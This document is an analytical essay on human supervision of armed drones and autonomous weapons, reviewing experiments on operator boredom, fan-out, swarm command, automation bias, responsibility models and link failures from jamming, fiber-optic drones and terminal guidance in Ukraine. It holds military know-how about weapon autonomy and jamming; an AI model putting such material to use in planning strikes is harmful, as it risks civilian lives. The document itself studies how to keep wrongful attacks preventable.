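The mission required each participant to act for 1.9 percent of the four-hour session, or about four and a half minutes. Participants found more to do and were busy for 11.4 percent of it. Video recordings showed that on average they gave the task their full attention for 34 percent of the session, divided their attention for 22 percent, and did not look at the task for 44 percent. One participant slept for nearly half an hour. Full attention fell after the first hour and had leveled off by the third.

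Distraction affected some participants much more than others. More than a third of the participants destroyed both hostile targets, and five destroyed neither. The best performer, a 19-year-old student with no military experience, gave the task her full attention 75 percent of the time. The runner-up spent about two hours in a political argument with his back to the screen, but turned round to check it some 42 times an hour. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), the journal article on the experiment, concludes from results like his that operators can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently. Four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the session.

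I would not extend that conclusion to aborts. Forty-two looks an hour is one every 86 seconds on average, and a 25-second missile flight can begin and end between two looks. That rate was high enough in the experiment because a target stayed on the map until someone dealt with it, and finding it a minute late made very little difference.

A crew that has just fired a missile will be watching it, because they chose when to fire and know that the next half minute matters. Boredom is a much greater danger with a human-on-the-loop system, where the weapon determines when to fire, so the supervisor has to stay alert the whole time.

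### One operator and several drones

Armed forces would like one person to control many vehicles, where a single large drone now needs a crew. The usual way to estimate how many is a ratio called fan-out:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle performs acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance. If each drone can go four minutes unattended and then needs one minute of work, an operator can attend to four others in the meantime. The fan-out, the number of drones one operator can handle, is therefore 5.

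Cummings and Mitchell pointed out that this assumes a perfect operator, who turns to each vehicle the instant it needs help. Real vehicles wait, and for three reasons. A vehicle waits while the operator works out its problem and sends the solution. It may also wait in a queue, because the operator is dealing with another vehicle. And it waits when the operator has not realized that anything is wrong, which they call waiting caused by a loss of situation awareness. The first wait is already part of IT. They added the other two as WT:

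fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

One minute of waiting in the example above cuts the fan-out from 5 to 3.

In an experiment to measure the waits, 12 people supervised four simulated armed drones on a mission against enemy air defenses. Nine were serving officers or officer cadets, and none had flown drones operationally. Each had 90 to 120 minutes of training, then two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Three people used each of the four versions of the software. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired by itself when the rules of engagement allowed, and the operator had 30 seconds to veto each action.

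| Why the vehicle waited | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Operator working on its problem | 81.5 s | 57.6 s |
| Operator busy with another vehicle | 35.0 s | 43.4 s |
| Operator unaware of the problem | 263.7 s | 239.7 s |

Cummings and Mitchell do not make clear whether these times are averages per event or totals per session, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the proportions are more useful than the seconds. Lack of awareness accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. With waiting included, the number of drones one person could control in the harder session fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software. The drop was smallest with the 30-second veto, but even there people left vehicles waiting because they had not noticed that something was wrong. Typically they let a drone circle for no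 reason, or let it fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it.

The results call for caution because only three people used each version, which the paper acknowledges is very few. The researchers also counted an operator as unaware whenever a vehicle had a problem and the operator was not clicking on anything, even if the operator had seen the problem and was thinking about it. Some of the 263.7 seconds therefore probably belongs in the first row.

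Other experiments have produced very different limits on how many vehicles one person can control. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which the number ranged from 1 to 12 aircraft. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, describes a study in which operators redirected missiles in flight while answering messages. They managed up to 16 missiles before their performance fell, close to the 17 aircraft that air traffic controllers could handle in similar research. The limit is lower when operators have to do more by hand for each vehicle.

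None of these numbers is a safe ratio of vehicles to operators when an operator may have to abort. Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can keep working acceptably, and a surveillance drone that waits a minute for new orders may still be working acceptably. An operator who needs to abort has to respond within the abort window every time.

A simple model shows how quickly extra vehicles use up that window. Suppose that an operator watches several weapons in their final run and looks at each for five seconds in turn. The warning sign stays visible, and the operator recognizes it at the first look and needs the usual three seconds from then on. With N weapons, the average wait before that first look is 5 × (N − 1)² / 2N seconds, which is 1.25 seconds for two weapons and 5.6 for four. The share of signs that come early enough is then:

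| Weapons watched at once | Hellfire | Small attack drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 54% |
| 2 | 55% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 21% |
| 10 | 15% | 8% |

The five-second figure is invented, and a good operator would look longest at the riskiest target. But the model also assumes that the operator never misses a sign on the screen in front of them that they should abort, which overstates how reliably operators notice.

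### One commander and a swarm

The largest field test of one person supervising many vehicles was OFFSET, a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!", based on the program's final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021, where small drones and ground robots searched a mock town for a high-value target. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had about 80 to 90 real vehicles and at least 30 simulated ones. Two commanders took turns running it from a virtual-reality headset, out of sight of the vehicles.

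The commanders chose a "play" and made small adjustments to it rather than steering the vehicles. In an account from Oregon State University, Adams compared them to a quarterback. A typical order was to survey a building, and the software could pick the vehicles for it. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and an algorithm used these readings to estimate total workload every five seconds. It classed the commander as overloaded in 377 of 12,181 estimates, or about 3 percent.

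The commander was overloaded more often than average during some periods. When distinguished visitors came to watch, the team launched as many vehicles as it could, and the commander was overloaded in 16 percent of the estimates from the first 35 minutes. The longest unbroken overload lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, shortly after the visitors had left, while the commander was trying to establish how many vehicles were still active, how many the simulated enemy had disabled and how many needed new batteries. A commander who does not know which vehicles are active would find it hard to notice that one of them is about to attack the wrong person.

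The study has larger gaps on aborts. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers used a modelled value for visual workload, the part of workload that matters most for spotting a mistake. The commander could easily send an abort by pointing at a vehicle and ordering it to stop or return to the launch area, but Adams and colleagues measured workload and mission progress and did not test how soon a commander would spot one vehicle in a hundred doing something wrong. The commander also had few mistakes to catch, because printed tags stood in for hostile fighters and noncombatants, and the vehicles looked up each tag in a table, which is far easier than telling real people apart. Adams said of the findings in the Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research*, "I'm not saying our work is a final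 solution that shows everything is OK."

The single commander also had help from other team members, who changed batteries, acted as safety spotters and relayed messages. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team that divided the human work among five roles. Its swarm commander planned the mission and tracked events but did not directly command the vehicles, and worked alongside a swarm operator and a "swarm health engineer". An armed force that wants somebody to be ready to abort could add a sixth role for that, although this would reduce the savings in personnel.

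*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment on how well people notice a drone vanishing from a swarm. In it, 34 people recruited online watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones crossing a map. Between two and four seconds into each clip, one drone vanished, and the viewer then had to report which of four colors it had been. Adding or removing two to four drones from one clip to the next made no clear difference to accuracy. When the swarm grew by eight or more, accuracy was lower than for viewers who had already been watching a swarm of the new size. Accuracy improved slightly when the swarm shrank by that much. Several viewers described feeling stressed or panicked by sudden increases.

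The task involved no weapons, and the viewers had nothing to stop. As the researchers point out, software could flag a missing drone automatically. But in a real attack, the number of vehicles on the screen is likely to jump when a new wave arrives, which may also be when mistakes are most likely. If the effect holds for trained operators, they will be least observant at that moment.

### What improves noticing

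*Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, tested whether chimes could regain distracted operators' attention, using a version of the simulation from Hart's experiment. Nine students each did two four-hour sessions, one with chimes in their headphones at varying intervals and one without. The chimes produced no significant improvement, and the average score was slightly lower with them. Some participants found the chimes confusing because they were already paying attention. This group was distracted only 12 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent in Hart's experiment, so there was little distraction to correct. The most distracted participant did seem to benefit, scoring above the group's average with the chimes and below it without them, but one person is not much evidence. An alert triggered by an event, such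 as a person entering the area around the target, should be more useful than these scheduled chimes, but it works only if software can detect the event.

Helpful displays can also distract operators from the vehicles. One version of Cummings and Mitchell's software highlighted periods when the operator would be too busy and suggested changes to the schedule. In the harder session, its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked more problems than users of the veto system did.

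Giving the operator something to do has better support. Wohleber et al. describe two experiments on detecting threats to a drone. In the first, participants only had to detect warnings, and their performance declined within about half an hour. In the follow-up, they could destroy a detected target with a mouse click, and the decline disappeared. This is harder to arrange for aborts, since an operator whose weapon works properly has nothing to abort. Occasional drills with realistic false targets might provide such a task, provided that the operator could never mistake a real attack for a drill.

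Shorter watches would probably help too. The decline in the tank task began after about 45 minutes, so an armed force could change supervisors before then, though Wohleber et al. did not test this. Choosing the right people may also matter. Conscientiousness was common among the top performers in the boredom experiment, according to MIT News, but Cummings warned that conscientious people might hesitate to fire. That hesitation might be an advantage in someone whose only job is to stop attacks.

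The simplest measure is to give the operator fewer weapons to watch during an attack. One person could supervise four drones while they search, then hand three to colleagues or hold them back when the fourth begins its attack. In the model above, that would raise the share of warning signs that come early enough from 38 to 60 percent for the Hellfire, and from 21 to 54 percent for the small drone. This requires few extra operators when attacks come one at a time, but a mass attack, where many weapons strike within the same few seconds, would need almost as many operators as weapons.

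## Does the operator judge better than the machine when there is time?

Even if the operator is watching the right screen, the link works and a full minute remains, an abort helps only if the operator can tell a wrongful attack from a rightful one. Often software has already classified the object as a target, so the operator has to correctly reject that classification.

People err by trusting a machine too much or too little. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, leads operators to allow wrongful attacks. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, leads them to stop rightful ones. Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm.

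### When a machine contradicts a person

Mary Cummings, who supervised the boredom experiment, reported an early military case in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). Her participants redirected Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight to newly found targets while software recommended what to do. Their decisions became less accurate when the recommendation was wrong. The task resembles an abort because the weapon is already in flight, but participants chose how to use missiles and did not have to judge whether an attack was wrongful.

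Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, came closer to that judgment. In their first experiment, 135 people worked with a humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen. In the second, 423 people each worked online with one of three virtual robots. The researchers reminded all participants that mistakes could kill children.

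Each participant did 12 trials. In each, eight gray images of places appeared for 0.65 seconds apiece, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One of the places then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, with equal probability. The participant then chose again and decided whether to fire a missile.

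| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision to fire or withdraw when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people the robot contradicted ended up being right less than half the time. The robot's appearance made little difference. People still changed their identifications in 65.1 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box.

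Deferring to the robot could have been reasonable. The robot said it could make mistakes, but participants in the second experiment rated its ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own only 2.85. If those ratings had been right, changing their answers would often have been sensible. Nobody told participants how accurate they or the robot had been, and they would have struggled to work it out from how often the robot disagreed with them. If their errors were unrelated, a robot that was right 90 percent of the time would have contradicted a participant who was right 72 percent of the time in about four trials out of 12. The guessing robot did so in about six. Drone crews may also wait a long time to learn who was at the target, or never learn.

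Participants gave up an "enemy" identification more readily than a "civilian" one, which is somewhat reassuring. However, they were civilians doing a memory test, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the test to reproduce military target identification. Participants also could not check the symbol again after it disappeared.

People seem warier of a machine's advice when the question is openly moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a program could understand right and wrong, and none described following the robot blindly. But people's written reasons are weak evidence of what influenced them. An operator may also distrust software about whether an attack is acceptable but trust it about whether a man is carrying a rifle, and whether he is carrying one may largely determine whether the operator finds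 the attack acceptable.

### When people can check the answer

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants could change their answer after receiving advice attributed to an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those who knew most.

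Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Each person had to identify ten aircraft, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the five easier rounds, all the features needed for a correct answer were at least partly visible, and participants had a guide to compare them with.

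When the AI's advice was wrong in these easier rounds, the cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3 percent of trials, and the comparison group did so in 18.2 percent. These estimates adjust for age, sex, skill in practice rounds, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, whether it was an AI or a person. The description had no such effect on the comparison group.

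The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the trials counted, and treats this as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high. The number of trials is about what one would expect if every easier round with AI advice were counted, so the count seems to include people who kept an answer the AI had just confirmed. For the same reason, the 8.3 and 18.2 percent figures probably understate how often wrong advice overturned a right answer, and they are not directly comparable with results from the robot experiments.

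Even so, the gap between the two sets of results is large, most likely because the aircraft was still there to examine. Training may explain some of the cadets' advantage, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of West Point's selection of cadets. It also did not test errors of omission. These matter most for humans on the loop, who will usually fail by letting an attack run because they saw no sign of a problem on the screen.

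### Measuring the person's share of the decision

Douer and Meyer (2018), two engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed a way to calculate how much a person adds when the machine is usually right. Their main example in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* is autonomous weapons.

The weapon encounters objects one at a time, and a fraction P_t of them are targets. The machine and the person each measure a different property of the object. For example, the machine might measure its radar signature and the person its appearance. Targets score higher on average, but the scores of targets and non-targets form overlapping bell curves, so neither observer can be certain whether an object is a target.

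An observer's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the observer is guessing. With a cutoff halfway between the centers, an observer with d′ = 1 is right about 69 percent of the time, and one with d′ = 2.3 about 87 percent.

Each observer calls an object a target if its score is above a cutoff. The best cutoff depends on how common targets are and on the costs of the two kinds of error:

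β = (1 − P_t)/P_t × (V_TN − V_FP)/(V_TP − V_FN)

An attack is worthwhile only when the observed score is at least β times as likely for a target as for a non-target. The V terms are the values of sparing a non-target (V_TN), attacking a non-target (V_FP), attacking a target (V_TP) and letting a target go (V_FN). V_FP and V_FN are negative because they are losses.

In the paper's example, 20 percent of objects are targets and the payoff ratio, the second fraction, is 2/3, so β = 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7. A ratio of 2/3 means treating an attack on the wrong object as less serious than a missed target. An operator who used this ratio would attack any object with at least a 40 percent chance of being a target. If a wrongful attack were ten times as bad as a missed target, the object would need a 91 percent chance of being a target.

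The machine now announces its classification, Y, which is either "target" or "not a target". The person combines Y with their own observation, demanding less evidence for an attack if the machine has said "target" and more if it has not. The person then chooses to engage or abort. The outcome, Z, is whether an attack takes place, and it always follows the person's choice. The person's share of the outcome is

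share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Z) is the uncertainty about whether an attack will take place, before anyone knows what the machine has said:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of each outcome z, and Σ means adding up over the outcomes. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's classification is known. To find it, one calculates the entropy separately for each classification and averages the results, weighted by how often the machine gives each one. If the person always follows the machine, no uncertainty remains and the share is 0. If the person ignores the machine, knowing Y does not help to predict Z, and the share is 1.

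In an invented case, the machine labels 20 of 100 objects as targets, and the operator vetoes 5 of those attacks and adds none. That leaves attacks on 15 of the 100 objects, so H(Z) is 0.61. Once the machine's labels are known, only the outcomes for the 20 labeled objects are uncertain, and H(Z|Y) is 0.16. The operator's share is 0.16/0.61, or about 27 percent.

The share measures how much the operator influences the outcome, for better or worse, so it would be the same if the operator had picked the five vetoes at random. It can also be small when the abort is very useful. An operator who vetoed only one of the 20 attacks would have a share of about 8 percent, but if that was the only wrongful attack, the abort worked perfectly.

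### What the model predicts

In Douer and Meyer's example, the person's share falls below 20 percent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. The share nears 100 percent when the machine is less than a third as sensitive as the person. It is roughly 40 to 60 percent when both are equally good, and 60 to 80 percent when both are equally poor, because the machine's advice is then of little use.

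These results hold for other target frequencies and payoffs, as long as the operator and the machine's designers agree on them. When they disagree strongly, the operator matters more. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, the share rises from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent if their values of β differ by more than a factor of ten. An operator who considers civilian deaths much worse than the designers did therefore has good reason to overrule even a very accurate machine.

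The paper does not measure any real weapon. It predicts that future weapons will almost certainly be better than people at telling combatants from civilians, which would shrink the operator's share, but the model provides no evidence for this prediction. The model assumes a rational operator who knows exactly how good the machine is, makes observations independent of the machine's, and is under no time pressure. It also requires abilities to stay constant, so it does not fit tired operators well.

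Under these assumptions, a human in the loop and a human on the loop have the same share, because the person has the same information and makes the same choice in both cases. The only difference is whether the person must press a button to allow the attack or to stop it, which doesn't change the share if the person always responds in time.

Whether attacks need approval or go ahead unless vetoed makes a difference when some responses are late. Suppose the operator would object to 80 percent of wrongful attacks, but in 20 percent of all attacks no response arrives in time. If attacks need approval, a wrongful one goes ahead only when a mistaken approval arrives in time, which happens in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percent of cases. If attacks go ahead unless vetoed, an objection arrives in time to stop 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of wrongful ones, and the other 36 percent go ahead. Requiring approval also prevents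 a fifth of rightful attacks, because no response arrives in time.

### What people did in the experiments

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on 60 students. The students played factory inspectors who had to reject defective items. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective ones tended to be longer than good ones. A red or green light showed a machine's opinion. The researchers set each student's sensitivity at 1 or 2.3 by changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. Every student worked with one machine of each quality, and the students learned after each item whether they had been right.

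| Person's sensitivity | Machine's sensitivity | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The model was accurate except when a weak inspector had a good machine. Students in that position took nearly four times the share they should have. Together with the machine they reached a sensitivity of 2.0, and they would have done better by always following the machine's light. Strong inspectors with the good machine reached 2.6, which was better than either alone but below the ideal of 3.0.

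In a second experiment, with 30 students of low sensitivity, their share was 43 percent against a predicted 12, almost the same excess. The experiment also included a machine with a very different cutoff, which caught nearly all defects but flagged so many good items that only about half of its red lights were correct. With that machine, the students' share rose to 85 percent, against a predicted 73. A weapon that labeled half its objects wrongly to avoid missing any target would likewise leave most of the sorting to the operator.

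The people in the robot experiments trusted a useless machine too much, but these students trusted a good one too little and overrated their own ability even with constant feedback. Neither group knew how its own judgment compared with the machine's, which an operator needs to know when deciding whether to abort. The students were judging rectangles, with up to 30 seconds for each, so their exact shares are weak evidence about drone crews.

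*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines a real workplace that is an extreme case of the model, an Israeli dairy where an alarm signals that a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. The alarm is right 99.975 percent of the time. Operators estimated that their own judgment of whether a tank was empty was right 90 percent of the time. Even when an operator doubts the alarm, the tank is 99.8 percent likely to be empty. Cleaning a full tank costs 5,040 shekels, and a needless check costs 750. The operator should therefore obey every alarm, so the operator's share of responsibility under the model is zero. Yet when presented with a case in which an operator had obeyed the alarm and ruined a tank of milk, the shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and the finance and quality managers gave similar ratings.

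The result depends on ruined milk costing only about seven times as much as a check. When the operator has doubts, the odds that the alarm is right are about 444 to 1, so checking is better if the mistake would be more than 444 times as bad as the check. Killing a family by mistake could well be more than 444 times as bad as a short delay in attacking a truck, and few people would expect target recognition to be as reliable as this alarm.

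For inquiries into a single past event, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, proposed two further measures. One compares the probabilities that the person should have assigned, given everything they knew, with those that the machine's information or the person's own would have supported alone. The closer they are to the machine's version, the less the person contributed. The other measures how reasonable the chosen action was:

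reasonableness = e^U(x) / e^U(x*)

The score is e^(U(x) − U(x*)), where U(x) is the expected value of the action taken, U(x*) is that of the best available action, and e is about 2.718. The best action scores 1, and an action 2 units worse scores 0.14. Because the score uses expected value, an operator who let an attack proceed on good evidence would score well even if the evidence proved false. But the score depends on the units. If an inquiry assigned twice as many units to every loss, 0.14 would become 0.02, so the inquiry would first have to justify its scale.

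### Why a less accurate person can still help

An operator who judges worse than the machine should leave it alone if both use the same evidence in the same way. Intervening can still be right if the operator has information that the machine lacks.

The appendix to Douer and Meyer's original paper gives an upper limit for the combined sensitivity of two observers with independent information:

d′_combined ≤ √(d′_person² + d′_machine²)

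If a person scores 1 and a machine scores 2.3, the two together can reach at most 2.5. With a halfway cutoff, that would reduce errors from about 12.5 to 10.5 percent. To reach this limit, the machine would have to show how strong its evidence is. With only a red or green light, the best possible result in the student experiment was still about 2.3, so a weak inspector could add almost nothing.

But overall accuracy is a poor measure of an abort's value, because some errors are much worse than others. Suppose that 5 of every 100 attacks a machine proposes are wrongful, and that the operator would recognize 3 of those 5 but mistakenly object to 5 percent of the 95 rightful ones. The operator would judge about 93 percent of the attacks correctly, compared with 95 percent for the machine. The abort would still reduce wrongful attacks from five to two, but it would also stop nearly five rightful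 ones. By the formula in the first section, that is a net gain if a wrongful attack does more than about 1.6 times the harm of losing a rightful one.

Suppose the operator relies on the same blurred video as the machine and is misled by the same things. The operator might then catch only one wrongful attack in ten, while making as many mistaken objections as before. Wrongful attacks would have to be at least 9.5 times as harmful as mistaken objections for the abort to be worth having.

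A second camera of the same type may add little, since dust or darkness can obscure the view of both. A soldier on the ground who calls "abort" over the radio is a better source, because he or she sees the place from another angle and may know who lives there. An operator may also know about a local truce or an evacuation that nobody entered into the software. By contrast, Douer and Meyer recall an example from the debate on autonomous weapons in which an operator in an isolated room authorizes an attack every time a light comes on. That operator is formally in the loop but cannot catch any errors, even with unlimited time.

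Operators may also fail to judge independently if they see the machine's answer too soon. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive the machine's advice, or showing it only on request. Such measures reduced overreliance in an earlier experiment on planning healthy meals. A drone crew could study the unmarked video and record a judgment before the software's label appears. But most of Holbrook's participants changed their answer when the robot disagreed, even though they had answered before it did, so the crew would also need to be able to look at the evidence again.

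## What happens when the command cannot reach the vehicle?

Even if an operator notices a mistake in time, judges it correctly and sends the abort command, the vehicle may never receive it. The vehicle then does whatever its designers programmed it to do when the link fails, which they decided before launch without knowing who would be near the target.

### How links fail

A jammer transmits on the frequencies a vehicle's receiver uses, so the receiver cannot pick out the operator's signal. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives unusually detailed figures on how often jamming succeeds. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian team that flew first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small single-use attack drones that a pilot steers using video goggles.

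Enemy jamming ended 31 percent of the team's sorties. Ukrainian jammers, switched on without warning the team, ended about 3 percent, and interference from other drones ended at least another 3 percent. In total, the link failed in roughly 37 percent of sorties. In 43 percent, the drone hit its intended target and exploded. These records cover one team on one part of the front, and they exclude missions the team declined, some of them because it expected interference.

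Jamming has remained heavy since then. Ukraine's 413th Regiment reported suppressing 696 Russian drones with electronic warfare in 19 days, or about 37 a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days without firing shot*. Dougherty and colleagues relayed a warning in 2002 that a few seconds of jamming might be enough if they came while the operator was aiming and releasing a weapon, which is also when an operator would want to abort.

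Hills, buildings and trees also block radio. Jajcay's pilots were often up to 10 kilometers from the target and began to lose the signal as the drone came down toward the ground. Suppose the small attack drone from the earlier examples flies its last 300 meters at 30 meters per second, descending steadily from a height of 30 meters. The operator's antenna is 10 kilometers away and close to the ground, and a row of trees 10 meters high stands half a kilometer short of the target. The trees cut the line of sight once the drone sinks below about 10 meters, 3.3 seconds before impact. The command has to arrive by then, so a warning sign must appear at least 6.4 seconds before impact to be useful, instead of 4.6. Even without enemy action, the share of signs that appear early enough falls from 54 to 36 percent.

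Ground vehicles can lose contact with their operators at any point in a mission. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) identifies the reliability of communications as the central constraint on Ukraine's ground robots. Developers have tried relay drones, which the enemy easily detects, and satellite terminals, which lose the connection under foliage. Russia had similar problems in Syria with the Uran-9, a tracked robot with a 30-millimeter cannon. A Russian defense ministry researcher told a conference in 2018 that its operators had lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Among low buildings, they could control it from only 300 to 500 meters away.

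Ukraine's drone boats mostly sail too far out for radio relays, so they depend on the satellite network Starlink. A Starlink failure can cut off thousands of vehicles at once. On 24 July 2025, a software fault took the network down worldwide, including along the Ukrainian front, for about two and a half hours. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, can also cut users off. It blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February 2026, and the Institute for the Study of War judged in *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* that the block was already degrading Russia's ability to strike supply lines at long range. An underwater vehicle without a cable or an acoustic link cannot receive commands until it surfaces.

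Sometimes the equipment fails. About a quarter of the drones Jajcay's team received had a fault that kept them from taking off. The most common faults were in two parts that an abort needs, the radio receiver, which takes in commands, and the video transmitter, which sends the picture.

### Fiber and terminal guidance

Both armies have found two main ways around jamming, and these have opposite effects on the abort command.

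One solution is to replace the radio with a glass fiber that unwinds behind the drone and carries both video and commands. Fiber-optic drones now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026). *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, gives their typical range in January 2026 as 15 to 25 kilometers. Later reports put it at 40 to 50 kilometers, and as high as 65 for some Russian drones. A Chinese company now sells 100-kilometer reels on the Russian market, according to *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026). In November 2026, Russia also stepped up its use of a fiber-optic version of the Molniya, a fixed-wing attack drone, according to *Russia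 deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (NV, 2026).

Fiber improves the abort because the link lasts until impact, even inside a building or a basement where a radio-controlled drone would lose its signal at once. The operator of a small attack drone can therefore use the whole abort window, though fiber doesn't lengthen it. The cable can snag on trees, and Jajcay explains that a drone that circles or doubles back may tangle it and lose control. An operator who aborts by steering away should probably aim for clear ground ahead of the drone instead of bringing it around for another look. In 2025, 10 kilometers of cable also roughly doubled a drone's price.

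The other way to overcome jamming is terminal guidance, which lets the drone finish the attack without a link. The operator marks a target on the screen, and onboard software tracks it and steers the drone until impact. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in the same 413th regiment and a former drone operator. He says many modern Ukrainian drones have such a target lock and can complete a strike after losing the video or the command link. One of them, the Hornet, communicates through Starlink and can lose its signal in a steep dive, so its operator may lose the power to abort even without jamming.

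The software can take over for the final 100 to 1,000 meters, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. At 30 meters per second, that takes 3 to 33 seconds. Michael Carey's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an article on the Lieber Institute's military law site, observes that when jamming cuts the link, the human role often ends at lock-on, hundreds of meters from impact.

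The military case for terminal guidance is strong. Kateryna Bondar, in CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found that autonomous navigation made drone strikes three to four times more likely to succeed. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes the underlying success rates, which rose from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Some of that gain comes from making up for unskilled pilots, but some comes from attacks that jamming would otherwise have ended, and in those attacks nobody can call the drone off by radio.

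An ordinary radio-controlled drone usually crashes or drifts off course when it loses its link, so jamming stops wrongful attacks as well as rightful ones. Jajcay writes that Ukrainian infantry with portable jammers switched them on when they heard a drone, without waiting to find out whose it was. The jammer gave them a kind of abort command that did not have to go through the operator, but it would not protect them from a drone that had already locked on to them by mistake.

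In these cases a person has still chosen the target. The Cipher Brief reports that full autonomy remains rare and that armed forces mostly use autonomy for terminal guidance, navigation through jamming and collision avoidance. A few drones now select targets without an operator, as *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) describes, but they raise a different problem from a failed link.

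### What silence means

Every remotely controlled weapon needs a rule for what to do when no message arrives. If the link fails, an attack that still needs human approval will not happen, but an attack that proceeds unless a human vetoes it can still go ahead.

Suppose the small attack drone locks on to a truck 10 seconds before impact, with the operator's approval. Three seconds later, a jammer cuts the link permanently. Two seconds after that, a child walks out from behind the truck. Five seconds remain, which is just over this drone's 4.6-second limit, so the operator would have had just enough time to abort if the link had been working.

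If the drone needs approval only once, it continues the attack after losing contact with the operator who approved it, and it hits the truck. The operator's video froze before the child appeared, so the operator does not know the child is there.

Now suppose the drone must receive an approval signal at least once a second, which the operator's console sends only while the operator holds down a switch. Trains use a similar device, the dead man's handle, which stops the train if the driver lets go. The drone detects that the signal is missing 4 seconds into the run and turns away. It needs 1.5 seconds to swerve, so it is clear of the truck 4.5 seconds before it would have hit. The child survives even though neither the operator nor the drone detected the child.

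That outcome is a reason to make vehicles abort an attack when they lose the link, but this rule would also stop rightful attacks. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of 1,000 attacks are wrongful and that the link fails during 30 percent of the final runs. Suppose also that operators with a working link stop half of the wrongful attacks and none of the rightful ones.

| | Silence means "continue" | Silence means "stop" |
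|---|---|---|
| Wrongful attacks stopped, of 20 | 7 | 13 |
| Rightful attacks lost, of 980 | 0 | 294 |

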